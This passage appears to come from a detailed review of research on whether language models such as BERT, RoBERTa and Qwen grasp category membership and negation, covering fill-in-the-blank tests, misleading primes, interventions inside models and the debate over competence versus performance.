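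Examples can also teach a shortcut. If the correct animal comes first in every example, a model may learn to choose the first animal. The researchers tested each set of examples on new items where this rule worked and on items where it failed. Most models did well on both when they had to complete a statement about the wug or the dax, but many chose by position when they had to say which animal had a property, such as a flat tail. Models further trained to follow instructions relied on the shortcut less, although one, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the first animal whatever the examples showed.

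### Category membership or similarity

A model that keeps track of the wug may still not be reasoning from its category. It could extend a property from birds to robins only because robins are similar to birds. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated these explanations by including nouns that resemble a category without belonging to it. They asked, for example, whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The word is invented, so the model can't answer from known facts about daxable things.

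One of their two measures of similarity came from a task in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. On this measure, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are:

| Noun | Similarity to "bird" | Is it a bird? | Answer from membership | Answer from similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| bee | 0.92 | no | no | yes |
| penguin | 0.82 | yes | yes | "yes" less often than for bees |
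| cabinet | 0.08 | no | no | no |

The full set had 2,016 true pairs and 2,016 false ones. Half of the false pairs used the nouns most similar to the category, and half used the least similar. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the answer that membership predicts for 79 to 90% of pairs. Their preference for "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure. The correlations alone are weak evidence that the models used similarity, because members of a category tend to be more similar to it than non-members. Even a model that used only membership would show some correlation.

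Comparing members only with members, and non-members only with non-members, avoids this problem. Within both groups, the models favoured "yes" more strongly for nouns more similar to the category. Membership still mostly determined the answer, with the models leaning on average towards "yes" for most groups of members and "no" for most groups of non-members. Llama 3 was an exception, leaning towards "yes" for non-members that people judged similar to the category.

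#### Swapping the judgement inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the model's computation that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". Their causal intervention used two questions at a time, for example one about birds and cabinets and one about birds and robins:

1. They ran the model on both questions and recorded its internal vectors.
2. A search procedure, trained on many such pairs, picked out the directions in a vector that seemed to carry the judgement.
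3. They copied only that part from the robin question into the cabinet question and left the rest alone.
4. They checked whether the answer about cabinets changed from "no" to "yes".

Interventions worked best in the middle layers, around the end of the second noun, where the model's answers matched the predictions in 80 to 90% of trials. A control in which the model had to answer with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" always scored lower, so the search had not simply learned the task itself.

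The researchers next applied the same intervention to pairs in which similarity and membership conflict, such as dissimilar members and similar non-members. Success fell from 80–85% to 63–67% with the odd-one-out measure, but only from 86–90% to 81–85% with a measure based on word use in text. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not keep category membership separate from similarity. The drop may partly repeat the earlier finding, though, because if a model already tends to treat bees as birds, copying its judgement about bees also copies the mistake. The intervention also shows that similarity has influenced the judgement by the time it reaches this part of the model.

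Closeness between vectors is a poor substitute for category membership. Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, tested whether distances between vectors followed the category hierarchy, for example whether a noun was closer to its direct category than to a more general one. The best model satisfied 70% of the comparisons, against 50% for random distances. Some failures are reasonable, because the comparisons also required a noun to be closer to a broad category than to another member of its direct category. "Robin" would have to be closer to "animal" than to "sparrow", although a robin is arguably more like a sparrow.

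### One category after another

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested category knowledge indirectly, by asking models questions about written descriptions made from labelled photographs. If the description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, the original question might be whether there was a dog. Further versions replaced "dog" with "canine", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". To answer these, a model had to connect the dog in the description with the category in the question.

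Each question came with four others that named a wrong category, such as "fruit". A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. The set, called TaxonomiGQA, has 148,020 questions and three scores. Suppose a model gets credit for "dog", "canine", "vertebrate" and "animal" but fails on "mammal":

- *Overall accuracy* counts every level, so the model scores four out of five.
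- *Conditional accuracy* counts only the more general words, and only if the model passed on the original noun. Here it is three out of four.
- *Hierarchical consistency* requires success at every level, so the model scores zero for this chain.

Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with versions trained further on images and text. In six of the seven pairs, the version trained with images did better on a test that contained no images. Without the written descriptions, most of these versions scored little above chance, so they had not memorised the answers from the original picture questions.

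One explanation is that images had taught the models more about categories. To test this, Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether a cat is an animal, a vehicle and so on. In most pairs, the model trained with images and the one trained without them did about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged category words almost identically in their output vectors, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The models trained with images seemed to have learned much the same facts about categories as the others but to use them better, which the researchers call better "deployment".

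Qin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the pair with the clearest gap, two versions of Qwen2.5. In the version trained with images, the vectors for questions with a true category were easier to separate from those for questions with a false one. All the questions in this comparison had the answer "no", so different answers could not explain the separation. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and comes from a single pair of models. Training with images may also give a model practice in answering questions about scenes, which could help even if the model learned nothing from the images.

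The result still shows why naming tests are not enough, since two models can be equally good at identifying a dog as a mammal but differ in how well they use that fact to answer a question about a dog.

### Categories that the model never saw in pictures

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether a language model could extend a category learned from text to images. They connected the language model to an image model trained without text. They kept both models unchanged and trained only a small network between them, which converted images into vectors the language model could process.

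In the strictest version, this network learned from questions about 1,216 specific categories, such as whether a picture showed a koala or a parrot, but none about the 53 more general categories, such as "bird" and "animal". The researchers then showed the system new pictures and asked about the general categories. It scored well above the baseline of always giving the more common answer. When they replaced the language model's learned vectors with random ones, performance was close to chance, so the information that parrots are birds must have come from text.

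This is good evidence that a category learned from text can apply beyond text, but it does not show how the system applies it. The simplest possibility is that the picture acts like the word "parrot", and the language model infers "bird" from that. If so, the model should still make the inference when the training labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this by reassigning labels, either only within a category, so that pictures of penguins might be labeled "crow", or freely, so that pictures of kayaks might be. The table gives results for the largest language model, Qwen3-8B. Scores are F1 averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, and random guessing would score about 50.

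| Labels in training | Score on unseen general categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Moved within a category | 79.8 |
| Moved across categories | 50.0 |
| Baseline: always the more common answer | 39.2 |

The system could still recognise penguins as birds after learning to call them "crows", but it could not do the same with kayaks. Xu and colleagues infer that the pictures in a category need to resemble one another, and that the model does not simply apply a rule that crows are birds. Results were also better for categories with more similar pictures, but how well the language model knew a category from text made no detectable difference.

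The failure with kayaks is weaker evidence about the language model than it may seem. Only the connecting network was trained, and it was trained on yes-or-no answers. This training didn't require it to turn a picture of a kayak into something that the language model would treat as the word "crow". The language model may have had the rule from "crow" to "bird" all along without the picture ever triggering it.

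### People also rely on similarity

Requiring models to reason from categories more strictly than people do would be unfair. Rodriguez and colleagues describe experiments by Sloman (1998) in which people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people might be judging similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy. On this view, a model's weaker inferences about penguins are no reason to deny that it has the concept of a bird.

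Such caution can be sensible. "Birds are daxable" is a generic, so it allows exceptions. Penguins are already exceptions to "birds fly", so someone who doesn't know what "daxable" means has some reason to be less sure that penguins are daxable. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite studies in which people often resisted drawing a default conclusion about an individual they knew was an exception to another rule.

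This defence covers only some of the models' errors. GPT-J gave properties to the wrong invented animal because of word order, which has nothing to do with how typical a bird is. It is unknown whether people would make the same mistake, because Misra and colleagues did not test any. Sloman's experiments also left out non-members such as bats, so they do not show whether people would extend a property from birds to something that merely resembles one. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may use category membership to decide whether a property carries over, while similarity affects how confident they are. If an experiment confirmed this, a model that was less confident about penguins would resemble people, but one that accepted bees more readily than penguins would not.

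## Negation in fill-in-the-blank tests

Word associations also affect how people read negated sentences, at least for the first few hundred milliseconds. Ettinger based BERT's negation test on *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), a brain study of this effect by Fischler, Bloom and colleagues.

### What the brain does with "A robin is not a bird"

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up small voltage changes as a person reads. One of these, the N400, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Category Mistakes Electrified* explains that most words produce some N400, but the wave is larger when a word's meaning does not fit what came before, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". A suitable word in unusually large type does not make the wave larger, so the N400 is not just a sign of surprise.

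Fischler and colleagues showed people simple sentences, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", one part at a time and asked them whether each sentence was true. The table uses the robin sentences to show the pattern they found.

| Sentence | True or false | Are the nouns related? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | true | yes | smaller |
| A robin is a tree | false | no | larger |
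| A robin is not a bird | false | yes | smaller |
| A robin is not a tree | true | no | larger |

The size of the wave depended on whether the two nouns were related, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first work out "A robin is a tree" and then apply the negation. Response times fit this account, because people are usually slower to accept "A robin is not a tree" than to reject "A robin is not a bird".

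The N400 reflects an early stage of reading, and a person with time to think can still take the word "not" into account. Ettinger chose tests in which the early response differs from the considered answer, because such tests should identify a model that uses only part of the information in a sentence. The aim was to find out what information BERT uses, not whether it reads as people do.

### BERT's score of zero

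Ettinger's published test set, NEG-136, has two parts. The first puts each of the 18 nouns from the category test into an affirmative and a negated sentence, each of which can end with the noun's correct category or a wrong one. That makes 72 items, but only 18 comparisons for affirmative sentences and 18 for negated ones. The share of negated sentences for which BERT prefers the true ending measures its *accuracy under negation*.

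BERT-base and BERT-large both passed every affirmative comparison but failed all 18 negated ones. A model choosing at random would get about half of the negated comparisons right, and its chance of failing all 18 would be about 1 in 262,000. The failures therefore show that both models consistently favored the associated word. The result is narrow, however, because all the sentences follow one pattern and the nouns come from only nine categories.

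The second part of the set comes from a study that challenged the two-stage account of reading. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, pointed out that "A robin is not a tree" is odd because people normally use negation to reject something that might have been true. They had students rate how natural sentences were, then measured the N400 in other readers. The natural sentences included "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous," and the unnatural ones included "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous."

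False words produced a larger N400 than true words when the negation was natural, just as in affirmative sentences, but true and false words produced similar waves when it was unnatural. Readers can apparently take "not" into account immediately if someone would have a reason to say it. Other experiments have had mixed results. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* lists three studies in which negation did not affect the N400 and three in which natural negation did.

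Ettinger used 16 of these contexts, which give 64 items. A natural one is "Most smokers find that quitting is very ___", ending in "difficult" or "easy". A less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins are very ___", ending in "good" or "bad". The scores rise in steps of 12.5 points, which implies eight natural contexts and eight less natural ones.

| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
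| Simple, affirmative | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, negated | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negated | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negated | 0% | 0% |

A model that ignored "not" would prefer the same ending in both versions of a sentence. That ending would be true in one version and false in the other, so the affirmative and negated scores would add up to 100%. The scores do add up to 100% for the simple sentences. For the natural sentences, BERT-large's scores add up to 175%, so it must have preferred the true ending in both versions of at least six of the eight contexts.

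For the less natural sentences, the scores add up to only 75%. In two of the eight contexts, both models must have preferred the false ending without "not" and then, when "not" was added, switched to the other ending, which had become false. The models were inaccurate in these contexts but still showed *sensitivity to negation*, meaning any change in a model's predictions when a negation is added.

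BERT-large's success with natural sentences also looks weaker given its full list of predictions. It ranked "romantic" among its top five words for completing a sentence about a fast food dinner on a first date, whether or not the sentence was negated.

Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on the natural sentences because sentences of this type are more frequent in its training text, not because they are natural. People often write that quitting isn't easy, but rarely that a robin isn't a tree. The explanation is plausible, but eight contexts of each kind cannot test it, because natural remarks are also the ones people write most often.

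Ettinger concludes that BERT "fails completely to show generalizable understanding of negation". She also warns that conclusions from such small test sets should be cautious, and that other wordings might give different results.

### Negating LAMA

Kassner and Schütze tested negation on a much larger scale, using 42,867 negated LAMA questions such as "Birds cannot ___". The questions cover birthplaces, Wikidata facts, common sense and general knowledge. They tested five models from 2018 and 2019: BERT-base, BERT-large, two versions of ELMo, and Transformer-XL, which predicts the next word.

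They did not mark the answers to the negated questions as right or wrong. Instead, they assumed that a question and its negation should have different answers, and measured how similar each model's two sets of predictions were. One measure was the share of pairs in which the same word came first. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the candidate words. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between word *i*'s two ranks, and there are *n* words, then (without ties)

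$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The table shows results for BERT-large and for the version of ELMo trained on more text.

| Questions | Number | ELMo: correlation | ELMo: same first word | BERT-large: correlation | BERT-large: same first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 0.96 | 22.9% | 0.88 | 20.1% |
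| Wikidata, one-to-one (such as capitals) | 937 | 0.93 | 56.5% | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Wikidata, many subjects sharing an answer | 20,006 | 0.96 | 89.4% | 0.85 | 45.0% |
| Wikidata, several answers per subject | 13,096 | 0.96 | 80.5% | 0.89 | 54.2% |
| Common sense | 2,996 | 0.96 | 53.5% | 0.89 | 31.3% |

The two measures can differ widely because the correlation gives no special weight to the top of the list. With five candidates, swapping the top two words changes the model's answer but leaves the correlation at 0.9. With thousands of candidates, most are poor completions with or without "not", so the correlation stays high.

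A reviewer raised the concern that a high correlation between predictions with and without "not" would prove little on its own, so Kassner and Schütze compared questions about different subjects, such as where Einstein was born and where Newton was born. In all but two groups of questions, changing the subject altered the ranking of predicted words more than adding "not" did.

BERT-large's first-choice word changed in at least 45% of cases in every group, so it did not simply ignore negation. Some of its new answers were correct, as these examples show. The percentages are correct only if the published figures are natural logarithms.

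| Question | First answer | First answer with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___ | fly (61%) | fly (74%) |
| Platonism is named after ___ | Plato (22%) | Plato (79%) |
| Quran is a ___ text | religious (37%) | religious (33%) |
| Lexus is owned by ___ | Toyota (25%) | Ferrari (37%) |

Ferrari indeed does not own Lexus. For "The capital of X is not ___", BERT's top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned" instead of cities. Kassner and Schütze consider this appropriate because few people write sentences about which city is *not* a capital. But in the first two examples, adding "not" made the false answer more probable.

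A fill-in-the-blank test also gives a model no way to abstain. Kassner and Schütze looked for a probability threshold below which they could discard answers as guesses, but no single threshold separated valid answers to positive statements from invalid answers to negated ones. In the Platonism example, a threshold high enough to exclude the false answer would also exclude the true one.

The overlap in first words measures how little the predictions changed, not how many were false. If a model wrongly predicts that someone was born in London, repeating "London" in the negated sentence makes a true statement. BERT-large's first answers to the original Wikidata questions were right only about a third of the time, so many of the repeated answers may have made the negated sentences true.

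Kassner and Schütze conclude that these models "largely do not learn the meaning of negation" and seem to choose words mostly because they occur with the subject. The examples about birds and Plato support this, but BERT's first answer often changed when "not" was added, so the word had some effect, though frequently the wrong one.

### Misleading words before the question

If BERT answers by association, an irrelevant word should be able to mislead it even without negation. Kassner and Schütze tested this with "misprimes", misleading words placed before a question. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but for "Talk? Birds can ___" its top answer was "talk", at about 82%, followed by "fly", at about 8%.

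They used only questions that BERT-large had originally answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. For "Munich is located in ___", the four kinds of misprime were:

- a random word ("Dinosaurs?");
- the right answer to another question of the same kind ("Somalia?");
- a wrong answer that BERT had itself ranked highly, though with a clearly lower probability than the right one ("Prussia?");
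- the same highly ranked wrong answer, followed by 20 short neutral sentences such as "Good to know."

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT-large lost.

| Questions | Number | Random word | Answer to a similar question | BERT's own wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
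| Wikidata, many subjects sharing an answer | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Wikidata, several answers per subject | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Misprimes did the most damage when they were BERT's own wrong answers. One such word was enough to eliminate nearly all its correct answers about birthplaces, and moving the word 20 sentences away hardly helped. Random words did much less harm, so the losses can't be explained just by the presence of an extra word. BERT still answered correctly after some difficult misprimes. It completed "Secular? Quran is a ___ text" with "religious", and when "Pigeon?" came before a statement about what type of thing a beagle is, it ranked "dog" just ahead of "pigeon".

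Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may not have learned facts, and may answer mainly by matching the current text with similar sentences in its training data or with words it has just read. This fits the results, since a misprime did more harm the more plausible it was as an answer. But the most plausible misprimes were chosen to be close competitors of the correct answer, so a small increase in probability could be enough to rank one of them first. This could also happen in a model that stored facts with some uncertainty.

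The form of the question may add to the effect, because in ordinary writing a one-word question such as "Talk?" often introduces a sentence about talking, which makes "talk" a reasonable prediction for the gap. Kassner and Schütze assume that people would ignore the misprime, but they did not test any people. They give one example of a misprime within a normal sentence: "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___". BERT predicted "Antioch", although the correct answer is "Jerusalem".

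From both experiments, they conclude that the models answer factual questions by something closer to "relatively shallow pattern matching" than to recall and inference. Kassner's doctoral thesis, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (2025), is milder. It credits the models with significant knowledge of the world, but finds that they contradict themselves so readily that it can be hard to identify what a model "believes".

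### Training BERT on an artificial language

Kassner and Schütze suspect that the negation errors arise partly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in the training text. They also trained BERT-base from scratch on a small artificial language without this imbalance. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects belonged to ten groups of 20, each with its own set of valid adjectives. If a subject x was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true.

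For 140 subjects, the training text contained all the true sentences, positive and negated. For each of the other 60, it contained only the positive sentences or only the negated ones, and the test covered the missing kind. A model trained on "x is good" should be able to infer "x is not bad", either from the pattern of opposites among the 140 subjects or from other members of the same group.

| | Sentences seen in training | Unseen sentences |
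|---|---|---|
| BERT trained to fill gaps | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| BERT trained to label sentences true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 |

BERT memorised its training sentences, including the negated ones, but did not extend the pattern to new sentences. Its exact test score is uncertain, because the paper's results table gives 0.2 while the appendix reports that accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. Guessing would also score about 0.5, since half the adjectives are true of any subject, so neither figure shows successful generalisation. If 0.2 is correct, BERT did worse than guessing, as one would expect if it often completed "x is not ___" with an adjective it had learned for "x is ___".

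The balanced text also means a shortage of negated sentences cannot be the whole explanation. Kassner and Schütze point to the training objective, which encourages a model to fill a gap by analogy with similar sentences. The sentence most similar to "x is not ___" may be "x is ___", and the word that fits there is usually wrong once "not" is added.

The second row of the table shows BERT's results after supervised training on sentences labelled true or false. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed. BERT labelled every unseen sentence correctly, so its architecture can represent the effect of "not", at least in a language this small. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT easily learns negation with supervision but fails without it.

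The two tasks are not directly comparable, though. When BERT labels a sentence, it is given the adjective and chooses between two answers, but when it fills a gap, it has to produce the adjective itself. The labelled data also included false sentences, marked as false, whereas the gap-filling model was trained only on true ones. A classifier could do well by learning which adjectives go with which subjects and reversing its answer whenever "not" appears. Because the task, the labels and the training sentences all changed together, the experiment cannot show that the gap-filling objective alone caused the failure.

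A fairer comparison would test both models in the same way, for example by checking whether the gap-filling model gives "x is not bad" a higher probability than "x is not good". The result also casts doubt on another of Kassner and Schütze's conclusions, that further innovations in architecture seem necessary for handling sharp distinctions such as truth and falsity. In their experiment, the existing architecture made this distinction perfectly once it had labelled examples.

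### When gap-filling was enough

In the follow-up study *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested gap-filling on a larger artificial language. They again trained BERT from scratch, this time on facts built from 5,000 subjects and 1,000 attributes in pairs of opposites. A typical pair of facts would be "Jupiter is big" and "Jupiter is not small". For some pairs, they left one fact out of the training data and tested whether BERT could infer it from the other, which it had seen only during training.

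With negation, BERT completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly, but only 20.54% of the unseen ones. It got 80.53% of the unseen facts right with implication, such as inferring that a dog has hair because it is a mammal. Kassner and colleagues argue that implication is easier because one rule about mammals applies to every mammal, while to use negation in this language BERT has to learn the opposite of each attribute from a very large number of combinations.

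Kassner and colleagues therefore cut the number of attributes in steps from 1,000 to 125, and with 125 BERT successfully applied negation to the unseen facts. Its training included no true-or-false labels, so gap-filling alone can sometimes teach a model to give correct answers to new negated sentences. Despite BERT's high score, the researchers judged that it had not learned the rule correctly. They concluded the same about symmetry, the rule that if Barack is married to Michelle, then Michelle is married to Barack. BERT got 98.40% of the unseen symmetric facts right, but it also treated almost every other relation as symmetric.

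## Whether failing a negation test shows a lack of understanding

BERT failed on all 18 of Ettinger's simple negated sentences. To conclude that it does not understand negation, we have to assume that a system that did understand negation would have passed. That assumption is often wrong for people, since a student who knows the material may do badly in an exam because of nerves.

### Competence and performance

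Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both without mentioning knowledge, so that the terms can apply to machines. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

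A model's test performance can differ from its ability, so a tester can wrongly credit it with an ability because it passed one test, or wrongly deny it the ability because it failed one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), links the first error to anthropomorphism. For the second, it uses "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for dismissing an ability because an animal does not show it in a recognisably human way.

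Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models guard against anthropomorphism but neglect the opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form of it is to reject a model's success because the model works differently from a person. They would credit a network with addition if it had learned a general method, however inhuman, but not if it looked up memorised sums. The other form is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. They describe three kinds of cause:

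- **Extra demands of the task.** People once outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as often as the user chooses. In a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for their jars, it wrongly chose "jars" after a few steps and correctly chose "glow sticks" after more.
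- **Interference.** Small networks that had already learned a general method for a type of addition still made errors until further training cleared away the answers they had memorised earlier.

Even punctuation can matter. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, ran another of Ettinger's test sets, in which a model has to complete short stories using common sense. BERT scored 3% without a full stop after the gap and 52.9% with one. The full stop cannot have taught BERT anything about the stories. (Ettinger's negated sentences already had one, so a missing full stop does not explain BERT's score of zero.)

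If researchers could blame any failure on some unnamed obstacle, no test could show that a model lacks an ability. Someone who defends BERT therefore has to name the obstacle and show that BERT does better without it. The comparison with people also has to be fair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in which researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from networks but excuse people's mistakes as slips.

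### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A model may fail a test because of how the researcher asks the question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can directly compare the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are", or can ask the model in words which is more likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

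Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model in a prompt. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Hu and Levy tried three ways of asking for each task.

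Reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The probabilities agreed less with the model's answers to prompts as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, a model's competence is the information in its probabilities, and its performance is how it responds to prompts.

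The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for these models, arguing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who stumbles over a complicated sentence can recover with more time, but extra time changes nothing for a model, because its weights and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities. Hu and Levy reply that models can correct their errors when they receive worked examples or write out their reasoning. BERT does not write out its reasoning, so Katzir's argument fits BERT better than newer models.

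These points do not account for BERT's wrong answers about robins. Ettinger, like Kassner and Schütze, read the probabilities directly, so on Hu and Levy's proposal their results are evidence about competence. Reading probabilities directly also does not always produce better results than asking the model, since Gemma did better on whether poodles are mammals when asked.

### Sentences that nobody says

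A more serious objection is that test sentences such as "A robin is not a ___" have countless true completions, which people rarely have a reason to write. Linguists distinguish semantics, which covers what a sentence means and when it is true, from pragmatics, which covers how people use sentences in context. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners expect a speaker to be informative and relevant as well as truthful, and "A robin is not a tree" is true but uninformative.

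*Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) discusses the prompt "Birds cannot ___". Completing it with "fly" makes a false general statement, but people might write "Birds cannot fly" in a multiple-choice exam, in a sarcastic reply, or as shorthand when looking at ostriches. True sentences such as "Birds cannot breastfeed" may be even rarer. A system trying to predict text might therefore still rank "fly" first, even if it understood "not" perfectly.

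Later evidence supports the idea that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on more than whether the sentence is true. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared ungrammatical sentences and pragmatically odd ones with normal versions. For most of the models, the drop in probability did not differ significantly between the two kinds. A model could therefore assign a low probability to "A robin is not a tree" because the sentence is odd, even if it had correctly registered the sentence as true.

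But "A robin is not a bird" is also an odd thing to write. The objection explains BERT's preference for "bird" only if people write that sentence more often than the one about trees, and neither can be common. If BERT's training data included few examples of either and BERT relied on the association between "robin" and "bird" instead, it did what Ettinger designed the test to detect.

#### How people cope with unnatural negation

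People can easily judge whether such sentences are true. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that readers took "not" into account at once when the negation was natural. Before that experiment, they had 30 students rate sentences from 1 to 5 for truth and for naturalness. The table gives the average ratings and an example for each type of negated sentence.

| Negated sentence | Truth | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
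| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous | 4.77 | 1.93 |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe | 1.25 | 1.26 |

The students found the true sentence about vests unnatural but had no doubt that it was true. The ratings somewhat overstate the students' accuracy, because Nieuwland and Kuperberg discarded sentences that the students had rated on the wrong side of the midpoint.

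Souza Filho and Hafri (2025), in *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, measured how negation affects the time people take to judge whether a statement is true. They told 75 people that a robot was learning to name coloured shapes and that an unreliable supervisor was commenting on its answers. The participants had to decide quickly whether each comment was true. When the robot had made no mistake to correct, they took longer to accept true negative comments than to reject false ones. When there was a mistake to correct, this difference was no longer significant. Accuracy was above 75% in every condition, so unnatural negation slowed people down, but they still usually answered correctly.

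The human participants knew they were judging whether sentences were true, whereas BERT only predicted a word. BERT's task is closer to the early brain response, which also failed to reflect negation when the negation was unnatural. Readers then work out whether the sentence is true, and a fill-in-the-blank test doesn't show whether BERT could do that.

The pragmatic defence also assumes that models have learned something like people's sense of what is worth saying. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) casts some doubt on this. The models it tested could tell plausible words from implausible ones, but their word probabilities did not consistently follow the effects of informativeness on human readers.

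### Supplying the context

Gubelmann and Handschuh tested their objection with items that contain all the information the model needs. In one item, Petra is an architect "who doesn't like to sail", and the text continues, "However, she does like to ___". Many answers are acceptable, but "sail" contradicts the text. The model has no stored facts about Petra that could interfere, and the remark is natural.

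They fitted the verbs to each model:

1. The model completed a sentence such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". For RoBERTa-large, the most probable word was "draw", at 21%.
2. They put that verb into the negated sentence, so that Jessica "doesn't like to draw".
3. They checked whether the model still predicted "draw" as the thing she does like.

The test is difficult when it uses the model's first choice of verb. Other items use verbs that the model ranked much lower. In the affirmative versions, the person "tries to draw as often as possible", and repeating the verb is fine.

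The best model repeated the verb in about 8% of negated items and about 52% of affirmative ones. In another experiment, the second sentence was about Cleopatra, who, unlike the first person, "does like to" do something. The RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time in this experiment, so they did not simply avoid any verb that followed "doesn't like to". Reminders that many other people enjoy the activity had little effect on the best model, but an irrelevant sentence about the weather raised its error rate to 30%.

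Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that their version of RoBERTa-large, which they had trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia, understands negation, and that models had failed earlier tests because they lacked context. Given this extra training, the model's score is not direct evidence of what models learn from pretraining alone. Its 8% error rate is also less impressive than it looks because it averages over easy and hard verbs. The rate was almost 14% with the model's first-choice verbs. For a version of BERT-large with the same extra training, it was almost 40% with first-choice verbs but about 2% with verbs that BERT-large was unlikely to predict anyway.

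### Controls with double negation and "very"

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found that the negated and affirmative items differed in more than negation. The negated items used "doesn't like to", while the affirmative ones used "tries to ... as often as possible". Some negated items also contained "However", and some affirmative ones contained "So", which signalled whether to expect a contrast. In the replication with ordinary RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, small words such as "does" and "really" also had large effects. The figures are the percentages of items in which the model repeated the verb.

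| Added to the last sentence | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44.2 | 27.3 | 24.6 | 3.3 |
| does | 31.8 | 25.1 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| really | 94.1 | 25.3 | 99.6 | 73.6 |
| both | 99.8 | 55.9 | 100 | 96.3 |

BERT-large made the forbidden prediction in 3.3% of negated items without "does" and in 58.3% of those with it, although "does" should make the contrast clearer. Across wordings, the gap between affirmative and negated items ranged from 4 to 34 points for BERT-large and from 7 to 69 for RoBERTa-large.

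Kletz and colleagues found another flaw in how the original experiment counted successes. If a model does not repeat the verb even in the affirmative version, then not repeating it after "doesn't like to" is no evidence that the model understood the negation. With "does" added, RoBERTa-large did not repeat the verb in 68% of the affirmative items.

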